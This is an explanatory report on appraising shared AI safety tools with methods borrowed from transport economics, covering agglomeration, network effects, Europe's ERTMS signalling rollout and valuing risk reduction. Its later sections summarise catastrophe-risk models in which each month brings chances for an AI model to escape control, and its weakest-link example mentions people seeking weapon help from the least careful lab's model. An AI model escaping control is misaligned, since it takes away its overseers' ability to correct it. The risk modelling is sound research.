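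The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A2.4 Appraisal of Productivity Impacts* (2024) gives a formula for this gain. Analysts first calculate each area's effective density, which the department now calls access to economic mass. They count the jobs that people in the area can reach, and give less weight to those that cost more time and money to get to. With the average weights for the whole economy, a job that costs twice as much to reach counts for about a third as much. The yearly gain in an area is then:

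gain = [(*D*₁ / *D*₀)^ρ − 1] × output per worker × number of workers

Here *D*₀ is the effective density without the scheme and *D*₁ the density with it. The exponent ρ is an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which productivity rises when density rises by 1 per cent. Suppose an area produces £10 billion a year, its density rises by 1 per cent, and ρ is 0.04. Since 1.01 to the power of 0.04 is about 1.0004, output rises by about £4 million a year. Even doubling the density would raise productivity by only 2.8 per cent. Still, in past appraisals where productivity effects mattered, they were generally between 10 and 30 per cent of the direct benefits.

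Displacement matters only if firms or workers move, in which case the analyst also has to count the loss in the places they leave. Suppose 500 workers move from one city to another, output per job is £80,000 in both, and density is simply the number of jobs. With ρ at 0.04, the second city gains about £1.6 million a year. The first loses about the same amount, whatever the sizes of the two cities, because a smaller city loses a larger percentage of a smaller output. The country gains from this effect only if output per job is higher in the city the workers move to.

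### How sure the elasticities are

Dan Graham, an economist at Imperial College London, and two colleagues estimated the British elasticities in 2009. They used official records of individual firms over several years to estimate how much each firm should produce from its labour, capital and other inputs, then tested whether firms in denser places produced more from the same inputs (Graham, 2023, *Potential overlap between agglomeration benefits and other elements of appraisal*). The elasticity was 0.024 for both manufacturing and consumer services, 0.034 for construction and 0.083 for business services, with an average of about 0.04.

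The standard errors are only about a tenth of each estimate, but they do not reflect the main doubts. Productive places attract investment and become dense, so productivity may partly cause density. Able workers and successful firms also tend to gather in cities. The team adjusted for such effects, but Graham warns that the adjustments are not foolproof.

Other studies suggest that the British average may be somewhat high. *Agglomeration and Transport Appraisal* (Laird and Tveter, 2023) discusses a review of 294 studies from 54 countries. The average elasticity was 0.072 overall, but the more robust estimates based on wages averaged 0.026, with a likely range of 0.015 to 0.039. In the £10 billion example, the gain would be between £1.5 million and £3.9 million a year over this range.

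Laird and Tveter describe the British figures as "becoming dated", though they are somewhat reassured by signs that elasticities are fairly stable over time. Analysts cannot simply substitute 0.026, because each elasticity depends on its own assumption about how quickly the effect fades with distance. Arup's *Transport Appraisal and Economic Density* (2024) sets out plans for a large new study to replace the figures. In the meantime, analysts can at least test whether a scheme would still be worthwhile with a much lower elasticity.

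### Counting the same gain twice

Each benefit in an appraisal has to be separate from the others. Graham calls this the principle of additionality, although "additionality" more often means the part of an effect that would not have happened anyway.

Suppose the five labs pass on £6 million of their £15 million saving to customers through lower prices. A promoter who asked both groups what they had saved could add the answers and report £21 million. The correct total is £15 million, because the labs keep £9 million and the customers receive £6 million.

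This assumes the appraiser counts everyone's gains. A British appraisal counts only gains to UK residents, so if all five labs were foreign, it would leave out the £9 million. But it would include whatever part of the £6 million reached British customers, since no one in Britain would lose that money. An analyst who left out every price cut as a transfer would then understate the benefit.

Overlap is harder to detect inside an estimate. A faster journey makes a firm more productive by saving staff time, which the analyst has already counted as a direct benefit, and may also do so through agglomeration. Graham's team measured density by straight-line distance because an elasticity based on travel time and cost would have captured both effects, and analysts would have counted some of the time savings twice. Analysts then apply the elasticity to changes in travel cost.

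Graham thinks this reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, since transport may also be better in dense places. Laird and Tveter point out that firms in dense places make shorter trips, and so have more time for productive work even without an agglomeration effect. They call the result an overestimate of agglomeration benefits rather than double counting, but the total would be too high either way.

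Nobody knows how large the error is. Arup's consultants recommend estimating the two effects together, but their simulation of a transport improvement in an artificial city suggested that double counting was unlikely to be a concern. In a companion paper for the Department for Transport, they accept that adding wider benefits to direct ones may still count some benefits twice. Graham still expects appraisals to be more accurate if they include agglomeration. That seems reasonable for railways, where dozens of studies at least agree that the effect exists and is fairly small.

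### Four wider benefits that a promoter might claim

Public trust brings a lab customers, and the lab would include their value in what it was willing to pay for a test suite. Some of those customers would come from rival labs, which is displacement. A customer might also pay more for a tested model because they expect fewer accidents. An analyst who counted both the higher price and the avoided accidents would count the same safety benefit twice.

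An independent safety test could reduce a plausible market failure. If buyers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, a careful lab cannot charge for its care, and some people who would benefit from a safe model will not buy one. An accident at one lab may also damage trust in all the others, which the first lab has little reason to consider. A promoter could support this argument by showing that buyers ignore labs' own safety claims but respond to independent results. Even then, greater trust is a benefit only if it is warranted. If a good score made a model look safer than it was, the extra use would do harm.

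**Faster adoption.** Suppose AI would earn a firm an extra £400,000 a year, but checking that the model was safe enough would cost £420,000, so the firm doesn't adopt it. A shared test suite then cuts the cost of checking by £50,000, to £370,000, and the firm goes ahead. The firm gains £30,000, not the full £400,000 that a promoter might claim. Similarly, a commuter who takes a job because of a faster train gains less than the full salary. Transport analysts generally credit each new traveller with half the saving of an existing one, since some new travellers gain almost the whole saving and others almost nothing.

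Wider benefits could include tax on the extra output and any gain from weak competition. However, anything else that cut businesses' costs by the same amount would bring the same benefits, so neither is a particular reason to spend money on safety. More firms would also be using AI, so the analyst would have to subtract the harm from additional accidents. Transport analysts similarly subtract the harm from congestion when a new road attracts traffic.

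The claim that a larger assurance industry is itself a benefit is the weakest of the four. Auditors' salaries are part of the cost of making AI safe, and if the auditors would otherwise have had similar jobs, their employment adds nothing to national output. Bringing them together in one city could make firms there more productive, but the places they left would lose out.

Exports might be an exception. The Department for Transport's review panel explains that when an exporting industry grows, it can push up British wages and prices, and foreign customers pay part of the increase. The panel considers this effect too small to matter for the vast majority of transport projects. It would matter for a test suite only if the suite won a great deal of foreign business.

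A promoter might instead argue that Britain could become a centre for AI assurance, but that no firm will move there until others do. The panel accepts that such co-ordination failures can keep an area poor. It also says that fixing them usually takes several policies together, and that a project's size alone does not show that it will transform a place. A promoter of a test suite would need to show that skilled staff, customers and premises were already available, and that only the suite was missing.

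**Knowledge spillovers** are a well-established market failure, since people often learn from work they did not pay for. But most people who learn from an open test suite will be its users, whose gains are direct benefits. A spillover occurs when, for example, a hospital's software team copies an idea from a suite it never runs. The idea might also help someone build a more dangerous model, which would count against the suite.

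Transport research has no separate estimate of knowledge spillovers that an appraiser could borrow. The agglomeration elasticity combines the effects of learning, shared suppliers and better-matched staff, and Arup's consultants doubt that researchers will be able to separate these effects well enough for appraisal. An appraiser could describe spillovers from a safety tool in the narrative, or include a rough estimate at level 3, but would have little basis for placing them any higher.

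### The missing elasticity for safety

The agglomeration formula is useful because economists have estimated ρ. No one appears to have estimated an equivalent for AI safety, such as the percentage by which accidents fall when labs do 1 per cent more testing. Using the transport figure of 0.04 would not help, because it describes output per worker, not accidents.

Estimating a safety elasticity would be difficult. Graham's team could compare large numbers of firms in many places, but only a few labs build the most advanced models, and the accidents that matter most are rare. A lab might also do more testing because its models are more dangerous, so testing might appear to cause accidents unless researchers could adjust for this. A figure based on one generation of AI models could also be wrong for the next, whereas agglomeration elasticities may be stable over time.

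It is also unclear what would replace density. Transport analysts give less weight to jobs that are harder to reach, but a researcher can download open-source software as easily in Singapore as in London. The number of organisations using a tool might be a better measure, especially if the tool becomes more useful to each of them as others join, but it would also count organisations that ignored the results.

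An appraiser can still work out how large the elasticity would need to be for the suite to cover its £10 million cost. Suppose AI accidents would otherwise cost £10 billion over the suite's lifetime, and the suite increases useful testing by 1 per cent. If avoided accidents were the only benefit, the suite would have to reduce those losses by 0.1 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.1. If the labs' £15 million saving is secure, the suite covers its cost even with an elasticity of zero. If they save only £5 million, the required elasticity is about 0.05. Officials could then ask the labs how often a failed test has led them to change or delay a release, and judge whether an effect of that size is plausible.

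## Counting benefits that depend on how many take part

The hypothetical £10 million test suite was worth £3 million to each lab, however many other labs used it. A telephone, by contrast, is useless if nobody else has one, and each new subscriber gives existing subscribers someone else to call. Economists call this a network externality, a gain or loss to existing members when another member joins. One more user on a crowded network, for example, causes a loss by slowing it down for the others. People deciding whether to buy a telephone consider their own calls and ignore what other subscribers would gain, so fewer may join than would be best for everyone.

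### Ten labs and a common test format

Suppose ten labs each write safety tests in their own format, so that no lab can run another's tests. A common format would let them exchange tests. Converting to it and keeping up with it costs a lab £0.5 million a year, and each member gains £0.1 million a year for every other member whose tests it can now run. With *n* members, the net gain to each, in millions of pounds a year, is:

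0.1 × (*n* − 1) − 0.5

A lab that joins alone loses £0.5 million. With three members, each loses £0.3 million, or £0.9 million in total. With six, each breaks even, and with ten, each gains £0.4 million, or £4 million in total. Six is therefore the critical mass, the number of members above which joining pays for each of them.

The scheme can settle with no members or with all ten labs, because no lab wants to join first and none wants to leave once all have joined. In between, some labs stay out even though the group would gain from having them. For example, the fourth lab to join would lose £0.2 million itself but bring the first three £0.1 million each, making the group £0.1 million better off overall.

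An analyst therefore cannot value the format without assuming a path of adoption. The table shows three paths over ten years. It counts only the labs' own costs and gains, discounted at 3.5 per cent.

| Path of adoption | Net value over ten years (£m) |
|---|---|
| All ten labs join in the first year | +34.4 |
| One lab joins each year | +3.5 |
| Three labs join and nobody follows | −7.7 |

The format, its cost and the gain from each partner are the same in every row, so an analyst who assumes ten members has largely determined the result. If the scheme will either attract all ten labs at once or stall at three, it breaks even when the chance of full membership is about 18 per cent. Officials could ask the labs directly whether the chance is higher than that.

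### How fast the value grows

In this example the total benefit is proportional to the number of pairs of members, which grows roughly as the square of the membership. Engineers call this Metcalfe's law. Going from three members to ten multiplies the total benefit by 15, from £0.6 million a year to £9 million. But the law holds only if the tenth lab's tests are as useful to a member as the second lab's, which is unlikely if the labs are testing for the same hazards.

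Suppose instead that each lab's tests have a 0.2 chance of catching a particular hazard, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* labs catches it is 1 − 0.8^*n*. That is 20 per cent for one lab, 49 per cent for three, 74 per cent for six and 89 per cent for ten. The third lab adds 13 percentage points, and the tenth adds fewer than three.

If catching the hazard is worth £1 million a year to each member, the scheme still needs six members before joining pays. A lab working alone would catch the hazard a fifth of the time anyway, so that share of the benefit counts as business as usual. At full membership, the ten labs gain only £1.9 million a year after costs, less than half of the £4 million under the first rule. The tenth lab brings the other nine £0.24 million between them, compared with £0.9 million under the first rule.

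Even this estimate may be too high. Labs recruit from the same universities and read the same papers, so they probably miss the same things. If the ten labs were five pairs with identical blind spots, the chance of catching the hazard would be 67 per cent. An analyst could check for this in a pilot by listing what each of the first three members found. If the lists mostly overlap, the benefits are already flattening, and a forecast based on the square of the membership would be far too high.

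### The sum, the weakest member and the best one

Both rules treat every member's contribution alike, but as Blomquist and colleagues argued, safety can depend on everyone's combined effort, on the weakest member or on a single success. Jack Hirshleifer analysed these three cases in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In the weakest-link case, each landowner on a low-lying island builds a stretch of sea wall, and the water comes in at the lowest stretch. In the best-shot case, several batteries fire at a single incoming missile, and only the best shot matters.

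Hirshleifer found that people free-ride least in the weakest-link case, because a neighbour's higher wall cannot make up for a gap in one's own. They free-ride most in the best-shot case, where everyone can wait for somebody else to do the job.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies the three cases to computer systems that several parties have to keep running. When efforts add up, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and the others do nothing. In the weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how much effort everyone makes, because the others gain nothing by doing more. Adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a new party may have little reason to take care.

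The benefits of writing tests for a shared suite mostly add up across contributors, as do those of filling an incident database, at least until members start reporting the same hazards. Running the tests and acting on the results is closer to the weakest-link case. Suppose four labs' models refuse 99 per cent of requests for help with a weapon, and a fifth lab's model refuses 60 per cent. Someone determined to get help will use the fifth, and raising the other four to 99.9 per cent would do almost nothing to stop them. An appraiser should therefore base this part of the benefit on the least careful lab, even if that lab is outside the scheme.

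An interpretability library is usually a best-shot good, because researchers will use the best one available and the second best adds little. Funding three rival teams can still be worthwhile, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. If each team independently has a 50 per cent chance of producing a working library, funding three teams instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one such library from 50 to about 88 per cent. Keeping a library up to date with new models takes many small contributions, so the benefit of upkeep again depends on their sum.

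### Thirty railway signalling systems

Cross-border rail signalling is a weakest-link good, because a train can run straight through from Rotterdam to Milan only if its equipment works with the signals on every section of the route. It also has strong network externalities, since each newly equipped line makes the equipment on a train more useful. Europe has spent more than thirty years trying to replace its national systems with a common one, the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS).

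Europe had about 30 incompatible national rail signalling systems, according to *A single European rail traffic management system* (2017), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's public auditor. An international locomotive has to carry the equipment for each country it enters. *The Economic Burden of Non-Standardisation of ERTMS in European Railways* (2026), by EIM, which represents the organisations that run the tracks, reports that high-speed trains such as Eurostar's need six to eight systems. Railway manufacturers began developing the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) around 1990, and the European Commission backed it as the replacement for all the national systems.

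Devices on the track send a passing train its position, the speed limit and the gradient. An onboard computer checks the train's speed continuously and can apply the brakes if the driver does not respond. In the more advanced version, the train also exchanges data with a control centre by radio, so the railway can do without trackside signals. The system works only if both the track and the train have the equipment. Infrastructure managers pay for the track equipment, while train operators and leasing companies pay for the equipment on the trains.

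ERTMS can also help within one country. On a busy 45-kilometre stretch of Swiss line, it let trains run at 200 kilometres an hour and only 110 seconds apart, which helped cut the journey from Zurich to Bern from 70 minutes to under an hour. An appraisal that counted only easier border crossings would miss such gains, although their size depends on how good the old system was.

### A good investment for Europe, but not for everyone who pays

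The EU first made ERTMS compulsory in 1996, for high-speed lines, without estimating the total cost. The Commission began estimating costs only in 2015, and covered just equipment and installation on the nine main international corridors. Its estimate was €100,000 to €350,000 per kilometre of line.

The auditors instead used the budgets of Denmark and the Netherlands, which were installing ERTMS on a large scale. These budgets averaged €1.44 million per kilometre, including testing, staff training and the renewal of interlockings, the machinery that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. At that rate, equipping tracks and trains could cost up to €80 billion for the corridors by 2030, or €190 billion for the wider trans-European network by 2050.

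Two countries are weak evidence for a figure covering the whole EU. The auditors also acknowledged that railways might have to do some of this work anyway, to replace ageing signals. That part belongs in business as usual, so charging all the work to ERTMS would overstate the cost. Counting only the new equipment, however, would leave out work that ERTMS needs in order to run.

The benefits still appear to exceed the costs for Europe as a whole. A 2016 study for the Commission found a positive result on every corridor, but generally only in the long term. Briginshaw (2020) reports in *Will ERTMS ever reach critical mass in Europe?* that a later study put the average rate of return at 9.6 per cent, with a range from 6.8 to 13.4 per cent. This is the discount rate at which benefits would equal costs, so the investment passes comfortably at the British rate of 3.5 per cent. Matthias Ruete, the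 Commission's coordinator for ERTMS, accepted that the result did not hold for every section of track or every operator.

Denmark had good reason to switch because its old signals could not last beyond 2020. Germany already had two systems that worked well, one of which let trains run at about 300 kilometres an hour. Freight operators gain little from a system built for high speeds because their trains travel at around 100 kilometres an hour. Easier border crossings benefit only international trains, which make up just 10 to 15 per cent of trains in Germany, according to IRG-Rail's *Network access challenges following the deployment of ERTMS* (2024), a survey by Europe's rail regulators.

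The two groups of payers disagree about which of them gains more. Briginshaw calls infrastructure managers the main beneficiaries, because they save on maintenance while operators face high initial costs. EIM, which represents the infrastructure managers, suggests that the benefits may go mainly to the operators. The 2016 study could not settle this because it did not separate the two groups' costs and benefits. An appraisal of shared safety infrastructure should therefore report costs and benefits separately for each party that has to pay, as well as a total for society.

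Each side also has a reason to wait for the other. Ruete (2022), in *Supporting on-board European ERTMS deployment*, describes a "vicious circle" in which operators leave the equipment off new trains because few lines use it, and some infrastructure managers delay because few trains have it. Those who moved early could get little use from their equipment. In Poland, operators bought trains with ERTMS but could use it on only 218 of the 3,763 kilometres of corridor lines.

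The same problem makes it hard to appraise one stretch of line. The transport law agreed by the Council of the EU (2024) and the European Parliament requires projects on the trans-European network to pass a cost-benefit analysis, with allowances for some, such as those in sparsely populated areas. A single stretch may pass only if the analyst assumes that neighbouring countries will equip their own lines.

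### When members join different versions

By 2017 no train could run on every line that had ERTMS. Countries had installed different versions and adapted them to their own operating rules, and the specifications changed every two years on average. In Germany, upgrading a freight locomotive from the second main version to the third cost an average of €270,000, on top of the €420,000 to €630,000 its owner had paid to install the second. Kjenne (2026), in *Business case for operational and technical harmonisation*, a presentation for the ERTMS Users Group, argues that still no two installations in Europe are alike and that each takes about ten years from specification to operation.

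Incompatible versions can eliminate a network benefit even when everyone joins. If all ten labs adopt the common test format but split evenly between two versions, each has only four partners and loses £0.1 million a year. The group then loses £1 million a year instead of gaining the £4 million it would with a single version. Adoption figures would count all ten labs in either case, so an appraiser should count how many other labs' tests each lab can run.

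Converting a test format should be much quicker and cheaper than rewiring a locomotive. But AI models change far faster than railways, so a format might need revising more often than every two years. If revisions added £0.1 million a year to each lab's costs, the critical mass would rise from six members to seven.

### Where ERTMS stands in 2026

At the end of 2016, ERTMS was in operation on 8 per cent of the main corridors and in 10 per cent of trains. Eight years later it covered about 10 per cent of the wider trans-European network and 19 per cent of trains, according to ERA's *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026), a summary of Ruete's latest progress report by the EU's railway agency. On the core network, which has priority, the share was 17 per cent. (These figures are for the train-control equipment. The radio part of ERTMS spread much faster.)

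| Deadline | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 10,000 km of line | About 4,100 km by late 2016 |
| 2023 | About 15,700 km of main corridors | 12,400 km of the wider network by the end of 2024 |
| End of 2030 | The whole core network | National plans cover 51% |

The first target comes from a 2009 plan and the second from its 2017 replacement. The 51 per cent figure appears in Railway Pro's *Trackside ERTMS deployment*, another account of Ruete's report. An appraiser who had assumed that adoption would follow the official deadlines would have counted most of the benefits years too early.

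Trains may take longer still. Operators put about 850 vehicles with ERTMS into service each year between 2021 and 2024. At that rate, the remaining 36,000 or so would take more than forty years. Countries plan to go faster until 2030, but Railway Pro's *Only 19% of vehicles are equipped with onboard ETCS in the EU* reports that there are no plans for 51 per cent of the fleet.

The usual estimate of the total cost of ERTMS is now €74 billion to €111 billion. It comes from a 2020 plan by Ruete, which put the equipment alone at about €42 billion and attributed the rest to associated track work. EIM still uses this range in 2026, although the cost of adding ERTMS to an existing train doubled from €450,000 to €900,000 between 2018 and 2022. The 2020 plan allowed €5 billion for trains, and the more recent figure is €10 billion to €15 billion.

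Costs for existing trains rose, although the auditors had thought that larger volumes might bring them down. National variations are a likely reason. Design accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of such a project and official authorisation for another 20 to 30 per cent, and owners have to repeat some of this work for different countries. A forecast that a shared AI tool will get cheaper as more labs adopt it needs to be checked for similar variations between labs, since a tool that has to be adapted for each one may not get cheaper.

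Many of those who have to pay for ERTMS remain unconvinced. EIM quotes the ERTMS Users Group as saying in 2025 that major infrastructure managers "couldn't build a business case" for it. ERFA's *Evolution of ERTMS governance needed to move deployment forward*, a joint statement by associations of operators and leasing companies, also cites a weak business case. Both groups want more help from the EU, so they have a reason to stress the costs. But most have not installed ERTMS, which is consistent with what they say.

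### What moved adoption

Mandates had a limited effect on their own. From 2015, EU rules required new trains to have ERTMS, with some exemptions. Yet IRG-Rail reports that about 54 per cent of the trains that entered service between 2015 and 2019 did not have it. The Commission also chose not to take legal action against countries that missed the 2015 deadline for their tracks. This leniency was expensive because, according to the auditors, ERTMS costs about €300,000 in a new locomotive, a third of what it now costs to add it to an old one.

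Retirement dates for the old systems seem to have worked better. A railway that keeps both systems has to maintain both, and an operator that can still use the old one has little reason to switch. In 2017 the auditors found that the EU had set no deadline for removing the national systems, and they recommended binding ones. Luxembourg has allowed only locomotives with ERTMS since 2020, and its whole fleet now has it.

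Belgium decided to equip its entire rail network with ETCS after a crash at Buizingen in 2010 that killed 19 people. It finished equipping the tracks in December 2025 at a cost of about €2.8 billion, according to Bustos (2025), *Infrabel completes deployment of ETCS on the entire Belgian rail network*. From the end of 2027, every train there must have the equipment, and about 80 per cent of the fleet already does. Trains passed red signals 51 times in 2024, down from 104 in 2010, although an upgrade to the old system, completed in 2015, probably accounts for some of the fall.

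These two cases do not prove that the dates caused the change. Both countries are small and have many international trains, and Belgium also had a disaster to respond to. Dates can also slip, and Belgium postponed its deadline for trains by two years. The EU has since set its own dates. Countries must remove the old systems from the core network by 2040 and from the entire trans-European network by 2050. It is too early to see much effect. Some manufacturers are discontinuing the old equipment, as Global Railway Review's *What is needed to accelerate the overall deployment of ERTMS?* notes, and this may force countries to replace it sooner.

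If the tracks keep both systems during the changeover, at least 90 per cent of trains need ERTMS before the benefits appear, according to IRG-Rail. If the trains carry both, an infrastructure manager can remove the old system one line at a time and the benefits start sooner, but operators pay more at the beginning. Italy's infrastructure manager compared three timetables and found that the fastest, which would remove the old signals by 2035, had the best ratio of benefits to costs. It also wanted the EU to pay 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of equipping the trains.

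In the ten-lab example, suppose each lab spends £0.3 million a year maintaining its old test format, and can stop only when regulators and customers no longer accept results in that format. Setting a fixed date for retiring the old format would cut the net cost of joining from £0.5 million to £0.2 million and lower the critical mass from six members to three.

Payments for switching to ERTMS had less effect than they might have. The EU set aside about €4 billion for ERTMS between 2007 and 2020, less than 5 per cent of the estimated cost of equipping the corridors. In two of the funding rounds, applicants asked for about four to six times the money on offer. But half of the money allocated from the main transport fund between 2007 and 2013 was later withdrawn, largely because projects ran past the fund's deadlines. In the six countries the auditors visited, 70 per cent of the support for trains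 went to operators of domestic passenger services, who had the least use for a cross-border system.

Some later grants have been better aimed. The *List of selected projects CEF 2024 call* (2025), which sets out EU transport grants, includes €1.8 million for the freight operator DB Cargo to build prototypes for two variants of an international locomotive. Later locomotives of the same type can reuse much of the design and approval work done for the first, so a grant for a prototype benefits those who follow. *ERA ERTMS Conference Opening* (Schmidt, 2026), a presentation by a Commission official, proposes a label for ERTMS projects without national variations, which would improve their chances of EU funding. Early adopters also need some protection from later changes. EIM warns that they may have to pay for upgrades nobody had planned when they signed their contracts, and so lose out by moving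 first.

A government could bring the ten labs together in a similar way. If one lab joined each year, the members would lose a total of £3.5 million over the first five years, which a grant could cover. It might be cheaper to promise to refund the losses of any lab that joins the agreed version of the format. No lab could then lose by joining, and if all ten believed the promise and joined at once, the government would pay nothing. If only three joined, it would owe them £0.9 million a year.

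## Putting a value on harm avoided

The hypothetical £10 million test suite prevents £20 million of harm to people outside the industry. To defend that figure, an analyst would estimate how many deaths, injuries and losses the suite prevents, and then price them. Stolen money is already measured in pounds, and hospitals know what injuries cost to treat. Deaths are harder to price, and the analyst also has to guess the probability of any catastrophe that has never happened.

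### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Governments price small reductions in the risk of dying, based on what people would pay for them, rather than any particular person's life. Suppose each of the 70 million people in Britain would pay 20p to cut their own risk of dying by one in ten million. Together they would pay £14 million, and on average seven fewer people would die, so they would pay £2 million per death prevented. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life.

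Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys or from wages. If workers accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death each year for another $1,000 in pay, they are in effect valuing a statistical life at $10 million. Britain's transport figure is based on surveys from the 1990s and, after updates for inflation and rising incomes, is now a little over £2 million. US agencies routinely use $10 million or more, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, and the US Department of Transportation's figure has passed $13 million. A tool that cost £15 million and saved seven lives would therefore fail a British appraisal but easily pass an American one.

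At £2 million a life, the suite's £20 million benefit to outsiders is equivalent to preventing ten deaths. If the benefit were spread evenly over the British population, each person's risk of death would fall by one in seven million.

These values hold only for small risks. Someone who would pay 20p to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk would, at the same rate, pay £200,000 to avoid a one-in-ten risk, and most people do not have £200,000. Estimates of the value of preventing an AI catastrophe soon involve risks too large for these values to apply.

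### Jones's estimate for extinction risk

In Jones's model, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of human extinction, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a ten-year period. The person cares only about their own remaining life. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar would cost them as much enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. The condition is:

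*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. The elasticity *η* is the percentage by which the chance of extinction falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180. Jones sets *δ* at 1 per cent and *η* at 0.01, which gives a safety budget of about 1.8 per cent of income. Jones had to assume the value of *η*, which is the safety equivalent of the transport planners' *ρ*.

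The full version replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve along which each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the last. Jones assumes that unlimited spending could halve the 1 per cent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy in the model is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

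| Change to Jones's inputs | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5 |

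More effective spending does not always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP removed 80 per cent of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend would fall to 12.5 per cent, because less money would be needed. Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of inputs. The best spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, generally because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

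The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the value of life it is based on. Spending 15.8 per cent of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. It lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones also suggests in the introduction that removing the whole 1 per cent risk would be worth only 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

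The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts ten years of safety spending as if it were one year's. By Jones's own approximation, the first dollar of safety spending returns $3. If the model counted all ten years, that dollar would return 30 cents, and the best level of spending would be zero.

The case for large spending still holds at higher levels of risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With a starting risk of 5 per cent and all ten years of cost included, the best level of spending in the same model is roughly 8 per cent of GDP a year. So the result depends mostly on the starting risk and on how much risk a dollar removes. It also depends on the value of life, for which economists at least have evidence.

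### How safety knowledge lowers the risk

Jones's curve relates money directly to risk, without describing what the money buys. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan adds the missing step. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the hazard in every later month:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*, is the danger of having a model at a given level of capability, since each month brings new chances for it to escape control. The second, *k*, is the danger of moving up to the next level, and doesn't depend on how long the move takes. Knowledge, *S*, reduces both in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to it halves them. In Gan's baseline a lab adds about 0.086 a month, so eight months of safety research halve all later hazard.

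If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75 per cent chance means *H* is about 1.39. A year's extra safety research before capability advances would cut later hazard by nearly two thirds and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, but Gan chose the monthly figure to produce this result.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
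|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a second case | The AI Futures Project's judgement; Gan also reports the lower case |
| Chance after a 12-month pause | 40% | The AI Futures Project's judgement about a strict safety regime, which Gan treats as a pause |
| Knowledge gained per month | 0.086 | Gan's calculation from the 75% and 40% judgements |
| Learning that needs no computing power of its own | Half | Assumption |
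| Share of computing power for safety research | 5% | Assumption, close to the roughly 6% of research computing that Anthropic reported for one week in 2026 |

No experiment has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates of the real probability.

In that scenario, if customers give up computing power worth about two months of service to safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in the second case. Doubling the computing power for safety research speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the learning happens anyway. But the computing power customers give up is enough to raise safety's share from 5 to nearly 15 per cent for the whole period. Gan finds that the lab should favour safety over customers most strongly at the start,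 because knowledge gained in the first month reduces the hazard in every later month.

A shared tool would also be worth more the sooner it was ready. In Gan's baseline, though, three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of capability development, so a tool finished at the halfway point could still reduce most of it. That assumes the tool still works on later models, but a test suite can go out of date, unlike knowledge in the baseline.

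The model has no prices, so it does not produce a benefit-cost ratio. An analyst could try to price the harm avoided using the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, a fall of 24 percentage points in the probability of a catastrophe that killed everyone would be worth $2.4 million to each American. Few people could ever pay that much, so the figure does not measure what most people would give up to reduce the risk.

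### Unknown probabilities, extreme losses and precaution

Many critics would reject such calculations outright because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen. The surveyed researchers gave opinions, and Jones's random inputs are opinions too, since someone had to decide that the risk lay between 0 and 2 per cent. The usual reply is that officials cannot avoid putting a value on reducing the risk. A ministry that refuses to fund a safety tool because the risk is unknown has treated the tool's effect on that risk as worth less than its cost. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to leave the risk out, but it gives no reason to trust any particular number.

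In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman raised a more technical problem in work on climate change. Suppose each tenfold larger loss is only five times rarer. A £1 billion loss with a chance of 1 in 100 adds £10 million to the expected loss. A £10 billion loss with a chance of 1 in 500 adds £20 million, and a £100 billion loss with a chance of 1 in 2,500 adds £40 million. The total keeps growing as long as the analyst keeps adding larger losses. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a fat tail. If each tenfold larger loss were instead twenty times rarer, each would add half as much as the one before, and the total would never pass £20 million.

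Weitzman argued that limited data tends to produce fat-tailed probability distributions, because analysts who have seen few disasters cannot rule out very bad ones. He also used a standard assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these two conditions, the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

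William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It implies that society would give up almost everything to remove even the smallest chance of ruin, and people don't behave that way. An analyst can avoid the infinity by capping the loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. Jones caps it by counting extinction as the loss of the remaining life of everyone alive, valued at $10 million per person. Anyone who includes future generations will choose a much higher cap than Jones's baseline, and economic analysis can't determine which is right.

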